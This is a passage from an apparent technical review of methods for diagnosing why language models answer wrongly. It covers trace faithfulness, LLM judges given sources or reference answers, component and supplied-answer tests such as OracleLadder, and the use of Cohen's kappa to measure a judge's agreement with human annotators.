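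A developer can also change the question instead of the trace. *Position* (2026) describes a method that takes the factors a trace presents as decisive, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. In the Eiffel Tower question, the developer could replace Chaplin with an invented person whose birth date the question gives as 20 May 1889. This would distinguish two models that gave the same answer about Chaplin. A model that takes 15 May as the completion date should now answer "yes". A model that has the right date but compares only the day numbers should still answer "no", because 31 is greater than 20.

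Some definitions of faithfulness don't suit error diagnosis. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* requires a faithful process to be correct as well as connected to the answer. By that standard, a trace that accurately records a faulty inference would be unfaithful. The judge's instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the faithfulness of individual traces, allow for reasoning that is flawed but genuine, which suits diagnosis better.

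Even so, those instructions count logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps as signs of an unfaithful trace, and a composition failure can look the same. If a model writes that 31 March comes after 16 April and therefore answers "no", the trace is illogical, but it may accurately show how the model went wrong. A developer who discards such traces before diagnosis could remove many composition failures and make knowledge gaps look more common than they are.

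*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also points out that most faithfulness tests apply to a model or a whole response, not to individual steps. But a diagnosis usually depends on one step, and a trace that is faithful overall can still include a wrong date that had no effect on the answer.

Adding traces to ProDa would require changing the test. The developers could remove the 15-token limit and let the model reason before it answers, but it would then make different errors, and probably fewer of them. They could instead ask the model to explain the letters it had already chosen. That would keep the original errors, but an explanation written afterward could not have produced the answer. A developer who wants to diagnose errors from traces should therefore collect the traces and the answers in the same run.

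### Giving the judge the source

A judge without the relevant facts has to check an answer against its own knowledge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this matters by having the same judges assess the same texts with and without the source material. In one case, a user wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to build another storey, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give an average cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

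The researchers also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but providing the document improved accuracy far more than switching judges did.

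Kumar and colleagues tested whether judges could detect errors, not whether they could identify the causes. But a judge that misses a wrong fact is also likely to mislabel the error. If it too gives 15 May as the tower's completion date, it won't flag that date in a trace and may attribute the error to the reasoning instead. In another of their tests, though, judges without the source flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers, and a judge that flags correct facts this often will report knowledge gaps that don't exist. The missing source could therefore bias the counts in either direction.

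When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms (3.73 per error-free answer, compared with 3.36). With the full source, numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error it reported reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

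ProDa already stores a suitable chain for every question. Its developers could give the judge that chain instead of its ID, number the steps, and have the judge cite the step that the model got wrong. They would need to make sure that each question came with the right chain. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 with no source to 20.9 with a source from a different question.

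### Giving the judge the reference answer

The reference answer gives the judge the conclusion the model should have reached, and its effect depends on how many good answers a question has. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check news summaries against the original article, and its balanced accuracy was 0.769. When they added a correct summary written by a person, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618 because the judge flagged many more correct sentences. They suggest that the judge treated statements as unsupported if the reference summary left them out.

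The reference helped on questions with one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference alone. Part of this advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

Benchmark questions usually have one correct answer, so giving the judge that answer should help it find where a model went wrong. But a model can often reach the same answer by several valid routes, and a judge that compares the model's trace with a single worked solution may report a missing fact that the model didn't need. The same could happen if the judge received ProDa's chain, so the judge's instructions should allow for other valid routes.

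Reference answers can also affect a judge in ways that have little to do with their content. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially changed the scores judges gave. Those judges were rating responses, so the result doesn't show how a reference answer affects a choice between a knowledge gap and a composition failure, but it is a reason to test the prompt with and without a reference answer.

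Judges don't always accept the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned, and even strong judges often failed to grade by the new references, although their instructions required it. This is a fault in grading, but the conflict can be useful in diagnosis because the reference may be wrong and the apparent error an artefact. ProDa's prompt tells the judge that the model answered incorrectly and gives it no way to object, so a judge that spots a defective question must still invent a cause for the error.

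A developer can use such conflicts by having the judge answer the question before it sees the reference. If the judge's answer differs from the reference, a person checks the question before anyone diagnoses the error. The judge may be the one that is wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on single-answer questions without showing it the source or the reference. It flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and use that as the reference, although the wording of the two prompts also differed. A disagreement alone therefore doesn't justify discarding the question.

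## Testing the pieces instead of asking the judge

A developer can also look for the cause of an error by experiment. A component test is a separate question about one needed piece, such as the Eiffel Tower's completion date. A supplied-piece test repeats the original question with some or all of the needed pieces included. Software or another model still has to grade the answers, but grading a date is much easier than guessing the cause of an error.

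### Checking every fact first

Yu and colleagues test the components of a question separately. They collected 79 dated historical events and wrote four versions of the question about each one. They then used the events to generate 390 longer questions, which require the model to rank events, find one that followed another, or pick one that fell within an interval. Each longer question comes with sub-questions that each cover one of its facts. They count a wrong answer to a longer question as a composition failure only if the model answered every version and every sub-question correctly for all the events involved.

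The researchers also tried this filter on facts that the models could not have learned. They wrote 50 longer questions about events from November 2024 or later, after all the tested models' training data ended. None of the four models passed the fact checks for any of these questions, so none of their errors could count as composition failures. Without the reworded questions, the overall rate of composition failure was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

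An error that passes the filter can still be an artefact of scoring or answer format, so Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent composition failures from two other question sets, one with short questions about dates and one that added scientific facts. They kept 181 (72%) and attributed the other 70 to such artefacts. The model confused temporal order or the boundaries of an interval in 88 of the 181 cases. It gave the wrong type of answer in 31, declined to answer in 27, lost track of an intermediate value in 25, and attached a fact to the wrong event in 10.

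The 27 refusals fit the label poorly. The prompt told the models to report insufficient evidence if they were uncertain, and a model that does so has not combined anything wrongly. Without the refusals and the wrong answer types, 123 of the 251 cases (49%) remain.

Some of the remaining cases may also be artefacts, because at least three of the five published examples have a faulty question or reference answer. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model correctly answered Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the reference answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another asks for an event between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War, but its reference answer is the French Revolution, which began 90 years before the light bulb. Five examples can't show how common such faults are, but they make 181 look more like a maximum than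 an estimate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded the models' answers against reference answers, was also strict. In a sample of 225 answers weighted towards difficult cases, it accepted only 56% of those that a human annotator considered correct. Rejecting a correct answer to a longer question inflates the count, but rejecting a correct answer about a single fact removes a case from it.

### A ladder of help

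OracleLadder, the test of mathematical reasoning by Wang and colleagues, combines component tests with supplied-piece tests:

1. GPT-5.4 reads a problem and its solution and writes a roadmap, which is a list of intermediate steps with answers that software can check. The last step, which produces the final answer, stays hidden.
2. The diagnosed model tries each listed step on its own eight times. It passes if it solves every step at least once.
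3. The model tries the full problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with both the roadmap and the step answers. One correct attempt is enough to count the problem as solved at that level.

Each problem that the model could not solve unaided falls into one of five categories. The table also gives the counts for two of the six models.

| Category | Steps alone | Full problem | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.3-70B |
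|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap gap | All solved | Solved with the roadmap | 33 | 38 |
| Milestone-execution gap | All solved | Solved only with the step answers | 14 | 21 |
| Composition gap | All solved | Never solved | 118 | 171 |
| Missing-milestone gap | At least one failed | Solved with help | 6 | 15 |
| Capability gap | At least one failed | Never solved | 22 | 57 |
| (Solved without help) | Either | Solved with no help | 161 | 52 |

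Wang and colleagues use "composition gap" only for problems that the model fails even when given the route and the answers to all the steps. This is narrower than composition failure in the sense used so far, which would normally include the roadmap gap and the milestone-execution gap as well. In the roadmap gap, the model can do every listed step but doesn't find the route. In the milestone-execution gap, it can do every step but not within the full problem.

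They tested six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 354 problems. The composition gap was the largest of the five categories for every model. It covered 33–48% of problems, or 24–37% after the artefacts GPT-5.5 flagged were removed.

The lower range is still uncertain, because GPT-5.5 often disagreed with people about which problems were artefacts. Two of the researchers had labelled 74 of the same problems and considered 20 of them artefacts. GPT-5.5 flagged 6 of those 20 and 9 others. The totals of 20 and 15 are fairly close, so the corrected percentages may be roughly right, but the review does not reliably identify which individual failures are genuine.

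### Wrong roadmaps and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also gave the models misleading or empty help, to check whether a longer prompt would help whatever it contained. One of their 8B models solved 96 of the 354 problems with no help, and the same number with general advice to break the problem into smaller steps. With a roadmap for a different problem, it solved only 78. The correct roadmap raised the number to 123, and adding the correct step answers raised it to 140. The model therefore benefited from the content of the roadmap, not just from having one.

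The researchers also combined the correct roadmap with step answers from other problems. The same model then solved 119, almost as many as with the roadmap alone. For three of the six models, the difference in problems solved with correct and wrong step answers was small enough that it could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, solved 163 problems with the correct answers and 160 with the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models can recover from a wrong answer if they have enough room to reason.

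A developer therefore can't conclude that the model lacked a piece of knowledge just because it succeeded after receiving it. Supplying a wrong piece helps check whether the model uses what it is given. If the question about the Eiffel Tower states that builders finished it on 15 May, a model that relies on the supplied date should answer "no". A model that still answers "yes" is either using its own knowledge or guessing.

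The method also works outside mathematics. In a small trial on ten programming problems, Wang and colleagues replaced the steps with helper functions, short pieces of code that the full program can use. Qwen3-8B passed 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41% with a plan of the functions, and 89% with working code for them. With the working code, it solved all ten problems at least once, so none fell into the composition gap.

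### How a loose pass mark creates composition failures

OracleLadder counts a step as solved after one success in eight attempts. This loose standard can make a model appear to have pieces that it produces only occasionally.

Suppose a problem has two independent steps, a model solves each one 30% of the time, and combining the results adds no difficulty.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
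| Solves a given step at least once in eight attempts | 1 − 0.7⁸ | 94% |
| Solves both steps at least once | 0.942² | 89% |
| Solves the full problem in one attempt | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Fails the full problem in all eight attempts | 0.91⁸ | 47% |
| Passes both component tests but never solves the full problem | 0.89 × 0.47 | 42% |

When the model does the steps separately, it gets several attempts at each, so it can solve one on its second try and the other on its seventh. In the full problem, it must get both right in the same attempt. A developer who used only component tests would record a composition failure for 42% of such problems, although the model's only weakness is that it does the individual steps unreliably.

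Supplying the step answers guards against this mistake. The model no longer has to solve the steps, so it should now succeed if combining the answers is easy. Under OracleLadder's rules, such problems would not end up in the composition gap. If the model fails eight more times with the answers supplied, those failures can't be due to unreliable steps.

Some problems would still end up in the wrong category. Of the problems that pass the component tests, the model would solve 53% without help. It would solve another 25% with the roadmap only because it had eight new attempts, and OracleLadder would label these as roadmap gaps even if the roadmap made no difference. The remaining 22% would count as milestone-execution gaps. Both categories can therefore include failures that were partly bad luck.

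OracleLadder also neither tests the hidden last step alone nor supplies its answer. A model that gets this step right 10% of the time would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, even with every other answer supplied. A developer might want to call that a composition failure if the last step only combines the earlier results, but not if it requires another theorem.

A stricter pass mark is only a partial fix. If a model had to solve each step in at least six of eight attempts, one that solves a step 30% of the time would pass it only about 1% of the time. But applying the same mark to the full problem would create a new bias. A model that solves each of two steps 80% of the time should solve the full problem 64% of the time, and it would miss the mark about 60% of the time.

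A better test is to compare the model's success rate on the full problem with the rate expected from its success on each step. If the steps are independent, the expected rate is the product of the step rates, and only a result below it suggests difficulty in combining the steps. This takes more than eight attempts when the rates are low. At an expected rate of 9%, even a model with no difficulty combining steps would average less than one success in eight attempts.

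Yu and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the facts but allow only one attempt at the longer question. A model that gives each date correctly 90% of the time, with independent answers, would pass all ten checks on two dates (four versions and one sub-question for each date) about 35% of the time. It would then still get at least one date wrong in 19% of the longer questions. Unreliable recall could therefore explain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 3 errors in 25 on pairs of events, but it is a much less likely explanation for DeepHermes-3's 9 errors in 19.

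### Eighteen failures, tried again

Wang and colleagues checked what their composition gap contains by having two authors read 100 problems that one 8B model had failed at every level of help. In 50 of them, the roadmap left out a step the solution needed. Another 26 were artefacts, 5 were beyond the model's ability, and 1 had a step that made no sense on its own. The remaining 18 were genuine composition failures.

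If that share held for all 189 problems that the model failed at every level, genuine composition failures would make up about 10% of the 354 problems, compared with the 47% in the model's composition gap. The 10% may be too low, because the authors settled their 33 disagreements in favour of the other explanations. The 18 problems are the ones both authors independently called composition failures.

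When the same model had eight new attempts at each level, it solved 11 of the 18 failed problems at least once, 6 of them with no help. A model can fail eight times in a row even if its success rate is well above zero, and people can't tell that rate from reading the failures.

The researchers later wanted to read the model's full responses to these problems, but its hosting service had withdrawn the version on which it was based. They used Qwen3-8B, another 8B model, instead and gave it the answer to every step. It solved 16 of the 18 problems at least once in eight attempts, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. This time the researchers graded the responses by hand, which made a large difference because 14 of the 18 problems had a defect in the reference answer or a mismatch in answer format. In one case, Qwen3-8B got both parts of an answer right in all eight attempts, but the grading software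 marked them all wrong because it read only the last part.

One of Qwen3-8B's two complete failures is the problem described at the start, where it solved both steps every time but never the whole problem. In the other, the supplied step answers were wrong, and Qwen3-8B followed them to a wrong result. On the same problem, gpt-oss-20b pointed out the contradiction in several attempts and reached the right answer in seven of eight.

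Because the pass mark is loose, the 16 successes also include a probable composition failure. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps alone in all eight attempts but solved the full problem only once, even when given the answers to the steps. gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem every time. Qwen3-8B is a different model from the original, so its successes don't prove that the original model could combine the steps, but they do show that many of the 18 problems were poor evidence of difficulty in combining, even though two people had independently agreed on the label.

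Chance affects ordinary benchmarks in the same way. Wang and colleagues selected 35 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500 that Qwen3-8B had failed four times in a row. Given eight more attempts at each problem, without help, it solved 16 at least once. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four attempts and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. An even larger share of errors collected from a single run, as in ProDa, would probably not recur, so a developer should repeat the original question before looking for a cause.

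### Revealing the steps one at a time

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) supplies the step answers one at a time, rather than all at once as OracleLadder does, to find the point where a model needs help. A strong model breaks a task into steps and solves each one. It then writes several versions of the task, the first with one step already solved, the next with two, and so on up to the last step. The researchers record the fewest solved steps the diagnosed model needs to get the right answer.

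One task asks how much Janet earns each day from selling eggs. The model must add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total, and multiply the remainder by the price. In An and colleagues' example, a model fails the original task and fails again when the task states how many eggs Janet uses. When the task also states how many are left, the model correctly answers $18. The researchers conclude that the model can't combine the subtraction with the multiplication.

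That result shows where the model needs help but not why. The model may be unable to do this subtraction at all, or it may fail only when the subtraction is part of the longer task. A component test on the subtraction would show which is true.

An and colleagues did test steps in isolation for comparison, but some of the results are hard to believe. Their six models solved 78–94% of the original tasks in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, yet scored only 11–29% on isolated steps that required extracting numbers from text. A model can hardly solve most word problems without reading the numbers in them, so these steps more likely become unclear or hard to grade outside their original task. A failed component test can therefore be an artefact too, and wrongly suggest a knowledge gap.

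Two precautions in STaD are worth copying. STaD kept a task only if the strong model could solve every partly solved version of it. This removed many tasks with wrong step answers and reduced the hardest of the three benchmarks from about 1,320 tasks to 773. STaD also replaced the supplied values with uninformative text, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%, so most of the benefit came from the values. About one task in eight still became solvable without them.

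### Turning test results into labels

Once a developer has run the tests, a fixed rule can assign the label. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) use such rules for models that search the web before answering. They first set aside errors in which the reference answer or the grading was wrong. For the rest, they check whether the search found the information needed. If it didn't, the label depends on whether the search queries were adequate.

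They then test the model's reasoning separately. The model answers again with only the documents that contain the needed information. If it is still wrong, they label the error "interpretation". If it is right, they add the other documents from its search and label the error "distraction" if the model now fails.

Sometimes the original search was adequate and the model answers correctly in both new runs. These errors go into a residual class called "Randomness/non-reproduction". Hu and colleagues note that this label means only that the failure did not recur and doesn't establish its cause. A judge that reads a single wrong answer can't identify such cases, because it has no second attempt to compare it with.

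The search and reasoning tests are independent, so an error can receive both labels. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the failures reviewed included a reasoning problem and 28% included a search problem. A language model still grades the new answers and decides whether a retrieved page contains equivalent information, but these tasks are narrower than naming a cause, and a person can check each result.

In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B answered 17% of the 144 questions correctly without search and 70% with only the relevant documents in the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 35% to 71%. Missing information was therefore a major cause of error, but about 30% of answers were still wrong with the documents, some of them probably because the reference answers were out of date. The documents may also state a conclusion that the model would otherwise have to work out, so a developer who wants to isolate a knowledge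 gap should supply the separate facts and let the model combine them.

The same approach can label the error on the Eiffel Tower question as a knowledge gap or a composition failure. The developer repeats the original question several times. If the model usually answers "yes", the error did not recur and needs no further label. If it keeps answering "no", the developer asks for each date separately and then repeats the question with both dates supplied.

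| Separate questions about the dates | Question with both dates supplied | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a date | "Yes" | Knowledge gap |
| The model gives both dates | "No" | Composition failure |
| The model misses a date | "No" | Knowledge gap, with a composition failure as a second fault |
| The model gives both dates | "Yes" | Known dates not used in the full question |

The last row needs its own label because the model has the facts and can compare them when they are supplied. Wang and colleagues' milestone-execution gap is the equivalent for mathematics.

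A model can also get a yes-or-no question right by guessing. To guard against this, the developer can ask the reversed question, whether Chaplin was born before the tower was finished, and require the model to answer both versions correctly. A model that always answers "yes" would then fail.

### Where the tests mislead

The format of a prompt can change a model's answer. Yu and colleagues took 122 questions for which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had passed the fact checks and asked each one in three prompt formats. The model gave the same answer in all three formats for only 24 questions. It declined to answer 3% of the questions when asked for brief reasoning, 25% when asked for only an answer, and 46% when given a plain-text prompt. Component tests and full questions should therefore use the same format, or an effect of the format may be mistaken for a failure to combine facts.

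A tight limit on response length can also make composition failures more common, because full problems usually need longer responses than single steps. When Wang and colleagues stopped responses after 4,096 tokens, 54% of DeepSeek-V3.1's unaided attempts on a sample of 50 problems ended without a final answer. With a limit four times as high, the model solved 183 of the 354 problems at some level of help, up from 141.

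The label also depends on how the problem is divided into steps. Wang and colleagues had a second model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 problems, with seven steps per problem instead of about two. gpt-oss-20b passed all the component tests for 35 problems with the original roadmaps, but for only 2 with the new ones. As a result, 11 problems moved from the composition gap to the capability gap, although gpt-oss-20b had failed the full problem at every level with both roadmaps. When gpt-oss-20b had to solve only half of the steps, the two sets of labels agreed on 29 problems instead of 22.

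Splitting a problem into more pieces gives a model more chances to fail a component test, but splitting it into too few can leave a needed step untested. Such omissions can be common; half of the audited roadmaps left out a step. A developer can look for them by giving a stronger model the pieces and checking whether it reaches the answer, as An and colleagues do. But a strong model may fill in a missing step without mentioning it, so an incomplete list can still pass.

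The choice of problems affects the totals even more. Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and kept those that a small model failed even though it could solve the steps separately. This selects for composition failures, so the 354 problems are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how common such failures are, and the 33–48% figure doesn't apply to mathematics generally. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the model could solve the steps, they found no composition gaps among 35 problems from MATH500 and one among 38 from AIME, a mathematics competition. Those roadmaps had more steps, and the model failed most of the steps on their own.

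OracleLadder needs 16,992 attempts at full problems for each model, including those with wrong roadmaps and answers, and about 6,000 more for the separate steps. Short factual questions take much less time. Yu and colleagues ran a small model on 3,196 questions in about two minutes. ProDa's example report has 4,804 errors, and its reasoning chains contain about four relations each. Testing every relation eight times would take roughly 154,000 short answers, or less than two hours at that speed.

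Writing the component questions is harder, because each one needs clear wording and a correct reference answer. ProDa's stored relations would provide a first draft, but someone would still have to check them. A developer who can't do this for every error can test a random sample and compare the results with the judge's labels.

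## Measuring agreement with human annotators

Component tests take effort to write, so most researchers check a judge against people instead. They ask people to read a sample of the same errors and name the causes, then use these human reference labels as the standard. This shows only whether the judge interprets an error as a careful person would, and a careful person can also be wrong about the cause.

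### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from each of the judge's labels, so that a rare label contributes enough cases. Errors without a label, such as the 202 in ProDa's example report, need a sample of their own.
2. Remove the judge's labels and explanations, and shuffle the errors.
3. Have two people label every error separately, using the judge's written definitions and noting a reason each time. Measure how often they agree.
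4. Have the two people discuss the errors they disagreed on and settle on one label for each. This is called adjudication, and they still don't see the judge's labels.
5. Compare the judge's labels with the settled ones, both overall and for each label separately.

Annotators should label blind, without knowing which category the judge chose. The sample should also be new to whoever wrote the judge's prompt. Developers usually improve a prompt by studying cases where the judge and annotators disagree, and a prompt tuned on 100 errors will tend to do better on those 100 than on others.

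A developer must also decide what the two annotators see. If they see only the evidence the judge had, the comparison measures how well the judge interprets that evidence. ProDa's prompt contains no reasoning, so annotators who saw only that prompt would be guessing, as the judge is. If they also see reasoning traces and the results of component tests, the comparison comes closer to measuring whether the judge found the actual cause.

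### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people settle on labels for 200 errors, and the developer compares these with the judge's labels:

| | Judge: composition failure | Judge: knowledge gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: composition failure | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| People: knowledge gap | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 170 errors, or 85%. That sounds high, but a judge that called every error a composition failure without reading it would agree on 160, or 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

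κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge would agree with people if it assigned its labels at random, in the same proportions. People chose "composition failure" for 80% of the errors and the judge chose it for 85%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of errors. Both would choose "knowledge gap" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. The judge that always answers "composition failure" gets a kappa of 0.

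The same raw agreement can give a very different kappa. If people had split the 200 errors evenly between the two categories and the judge had matched 85 of their labels in each, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70.

Kappa doesn't show which errors the judge gets wrong, so a developer also needs the full table. In this example, the judge missed half of the 40 knowledge gaps, and 10 of the 30 errors it called knowledge gaps were composition failures. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.31 to 0.65, and the judge's true success rate on knowledge gaps could be from about 35% to 65%, because the sample contains only 40 of them.

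Sampling by label provides more of the rare cases, but it distorts the results unless the developer weights them. Suppose the same judge labels 1,700 errors as composition failures and 300 as knowledge gaps, and the developer draws 100 of each. People would find about 12 knowledge gaps in the first hundred and 67 in the second. Each error in the first hundred represents 17 errors in the full set, and each one in the second represents 3, so the judge found about 201 knowledge gaps and missed about 204. Without weighting, it would appear to have found 67 of 79, or 85%, instead of about half. The developer needs the weighted figures to correct the judge's reported totals.

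### A judge that was weaker on the rarer causes

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested a system that answers questions about long conversations. It stores the conversations, searches them for relevant entries, and gives those entries to a language model. When the answer was wrong, a judge chose one of three causes. In a retrieval failure, the system had not found enough information. In a utilization failure, the model received at least one relevant entry but still answered wrongly. In a hallucination, the answer contradicted the entries.

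Retrieval failures resemble knowledge gaps, and utilization failures resemble composition failures. The judge had an easier task than one diagnosing a model that answers from memory, because its prompt contained the entries the model had received and an assessment of whether each was relevant. Annotators labelled 200 of the same wrong answers:

| People's label | Judge: retrieval | Judge: utilization | Judge: hallucination | Share matched |
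|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure (154) | 147 | 7 | 0 | 95% |
| Utilization failure (39) | 16 | 23 | 0 | 59% |
| Hallucination (7) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 86% |

Yuan and colleagues report 85% accuracy for the judge, but the counts in their table give 176 of 200, or 88%. Most of those matches are retrieval failures. On the 46 errors that people labeled as something else, the judge agreed with them only 29 times (63%). A judge that always answered "retrieval failure" would have been right 77% of the time. The paper gives no kappa for these labels, but the counts imply about 0.65.

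The judge was better at deciding whether an answer was correct than at identifying the cause of an error. On 200 sampled questions, it agreed with people about correctness 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

Human annotators also put 77% of the errors in the retrieval category, which supports the researchers' main conclusion that retrieval failures are the most common. The labels on individual errors are less reliable. A developer who used the judge's labels to collect utilization failures would miss 16 of the 39.

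### Harder questions and finer labels

Agreement also depends on the questions and on the model that answered them. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) compared a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with human annotators on three sets of questions that require combining several documents. Seven categories described how a model's reasoning steps compared with the steps the question required. For example, a model might take every required step correctly, leave some out, or add irrelevant ones. The judge first listed the steps in the model's response and then chose a category.

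The judge agreed with human annotators 85% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA (the easiest dataset), 70% on HotpotQA and 65% on MuSiQue (the hardest), averaged over six diagnosed models. On MuSiQue, agreement was 47% for responses from a 7B Qwen model and 78% for those from a 14B version. A judge checked on one model's errors may therefore not do as well on another's.

Some of the drop in agreement between datasets may come from the mix of labels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of the models took exactly the required steps in around 80% of their responses. A judge that always chose that category would have agreed with people about 80% of the time, so an average of 85% is only a small improvement. On MuSiQue, the larger models reasoned fully correctly in only 45–65% of responses, so agreement of 75% there may reflect more skill. Yadav and colleagues report the judge's agreement only as percentages,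 so readers can't tell how much of the drop would remain after correcting for chance.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, measured how much the fineness of the labels matters. Coding models had to complete programs using functions that software libraries had recently added or changed. A classifier, which used simple rules for the clearest cases and GPT-5-mini for the rest, gave each failure one of six labels. Three of these labels covered choosing the wrong function, importing it incorrectly and writing invalid code. The researchers also merged those three into one, which left four groups. Two annotators labelled failures without seeing the classifier's choices. The table gives the kappas:

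| | Four groups | Six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and annotator A | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Classifier and annotator B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Annotators A and B | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Finer labels lowered agreement for the classifier and for people. The classifier's six-label results may also be too favourable, because they leave out failures that an annotator placed only in the merged group, as annotator B did for 51 of 143 failures. Agreement on the weakest labels was much lower than the overall kappa suggests. When the classifier attributed a failure to an incorrect import or the wrong data format, the annotator disagreed about a third of the time.

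These kappas are high partly because the labels describe where a program failed, and GPT-5-mini could read the program's error message. A judge deciding whether an error is a knowledge gap or a composition failure has no such message.

Agreement was lower when judges had to explain failures in their own words. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) wrote their own explanations for 297 failures from 12 datasets and compared them with those of several judges. The strongest judges' explanations matched the human ones in about two-thirds of cases. For GPT-4o, the share ranged from 94% on converting pizza orders into a structured format to 19% on questions from lifestyle forums, though the lifestyle set had only 21 failures.

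Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether two explanations matched. Strong models given this task agreed with a person on 85–90% of 50 test cases, so the two-thirds figure is approximate. The annotators skipped failures that had several causes or whose reference answers seemed wrong. Such failures are probably harder to diagnose.

Some of the judges' mistakes show poor reasoning about the error. In one case, the grading software searched a response for the exact text of the reference answer and found no match because the response gave a name in English and the reference gave it in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the response, but extra text can't stop software from finding a phrase. In another case, a question was ambiguous and both the model's answer and the reference were valid. The judge reported only that the model had left out the reference term,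 so it treated an artefact as the model's mistake. Other mismatches were less serious. For example, an annotator wrote that a response had reached its length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that it was incomplete, which was also correct but didn't give the cause.

### Blind labels and reviewed labels

Some researchers ask people to review the judge's labels instead of labeling the errors themselves. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on questions about experimental data, such as spectra and microscope images, and had two language models label the causes of 19,595 wrong responses. Domain experts then checked whether each label matched the error in the response. In describing this review, the researchers don't say how many labels the experts rejected.

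Experts can remove obvious mistakes this way, and they can cover more errors than a blind study of a few hundred. But a review doesn't show how often experts would have chosen the same label on their own. Two of the categories in this study were limited visual precision, where the model can't read a figure accurately, and prior knowledge override, where it substitutes a familiar pattern for what the figure shows. If a model gives a familiar but wrong value for a peak in a spectrum, either cause is plausible, and an expert may accept whichever label is already there.

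Suppose 30 of 100 errors have two defensible labels and the judge is right about the other 70. Reviewers who see the judge's labels might approve all 100. Experts who label the errors without seeing those labels would choose the same one as the judge for about half of the 30, so agreement would be about 85%.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. One judge scored each part of the result and explained any lost points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then assigned each deduction one of eleven failure types. Its choices matched the researchers' labels on 92 of 100 deductions, but the researchers also used their own reading to design the failure types and revise the prompts.

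The researchers had developed the eleven types by reading 100 deductions, apparently the same ones. They also compared the judge's labels on ten trial tasks with their own reading and revised the prompts to reduce the differences. After the judge had labelled every deduction, they found that it was using "other" as a catch-all, so they revised the prompt again and had it relabel the 376 deductions in that category, of which 111 moved to another. These changes may well have improved the labels, but the 92% partly reflects how closely the researchers had fitted the types and prompts to their own judgement, so it probably overstates how well the judge would agree with someone else on new errors.

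Another of their checks could correct mistakes in only one direction. The judge classified 659 deductions in which the agent had missed something the user needed, according to whether the agent had considered the need but not reported it properly, or had never looked into it. The judge then reread the 313 cases in the first group under stricter rules and changed 81 verdicts (26%). It did not reread the other 346, so any cases wrongly placed in the second group stayed there.

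Huang and colleagues also tested their scoring system by planting faults, such as wrong prices and citations, in agents' work. It caught 428 of 472 faults and wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unchanged items. A developer who has the resources only to have people review the judge's labels could test the reviewers in the same way, by deliberately mislabeling some errors and counting how many the reviewers correct.

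### Diagnosing school pupils' mistakes

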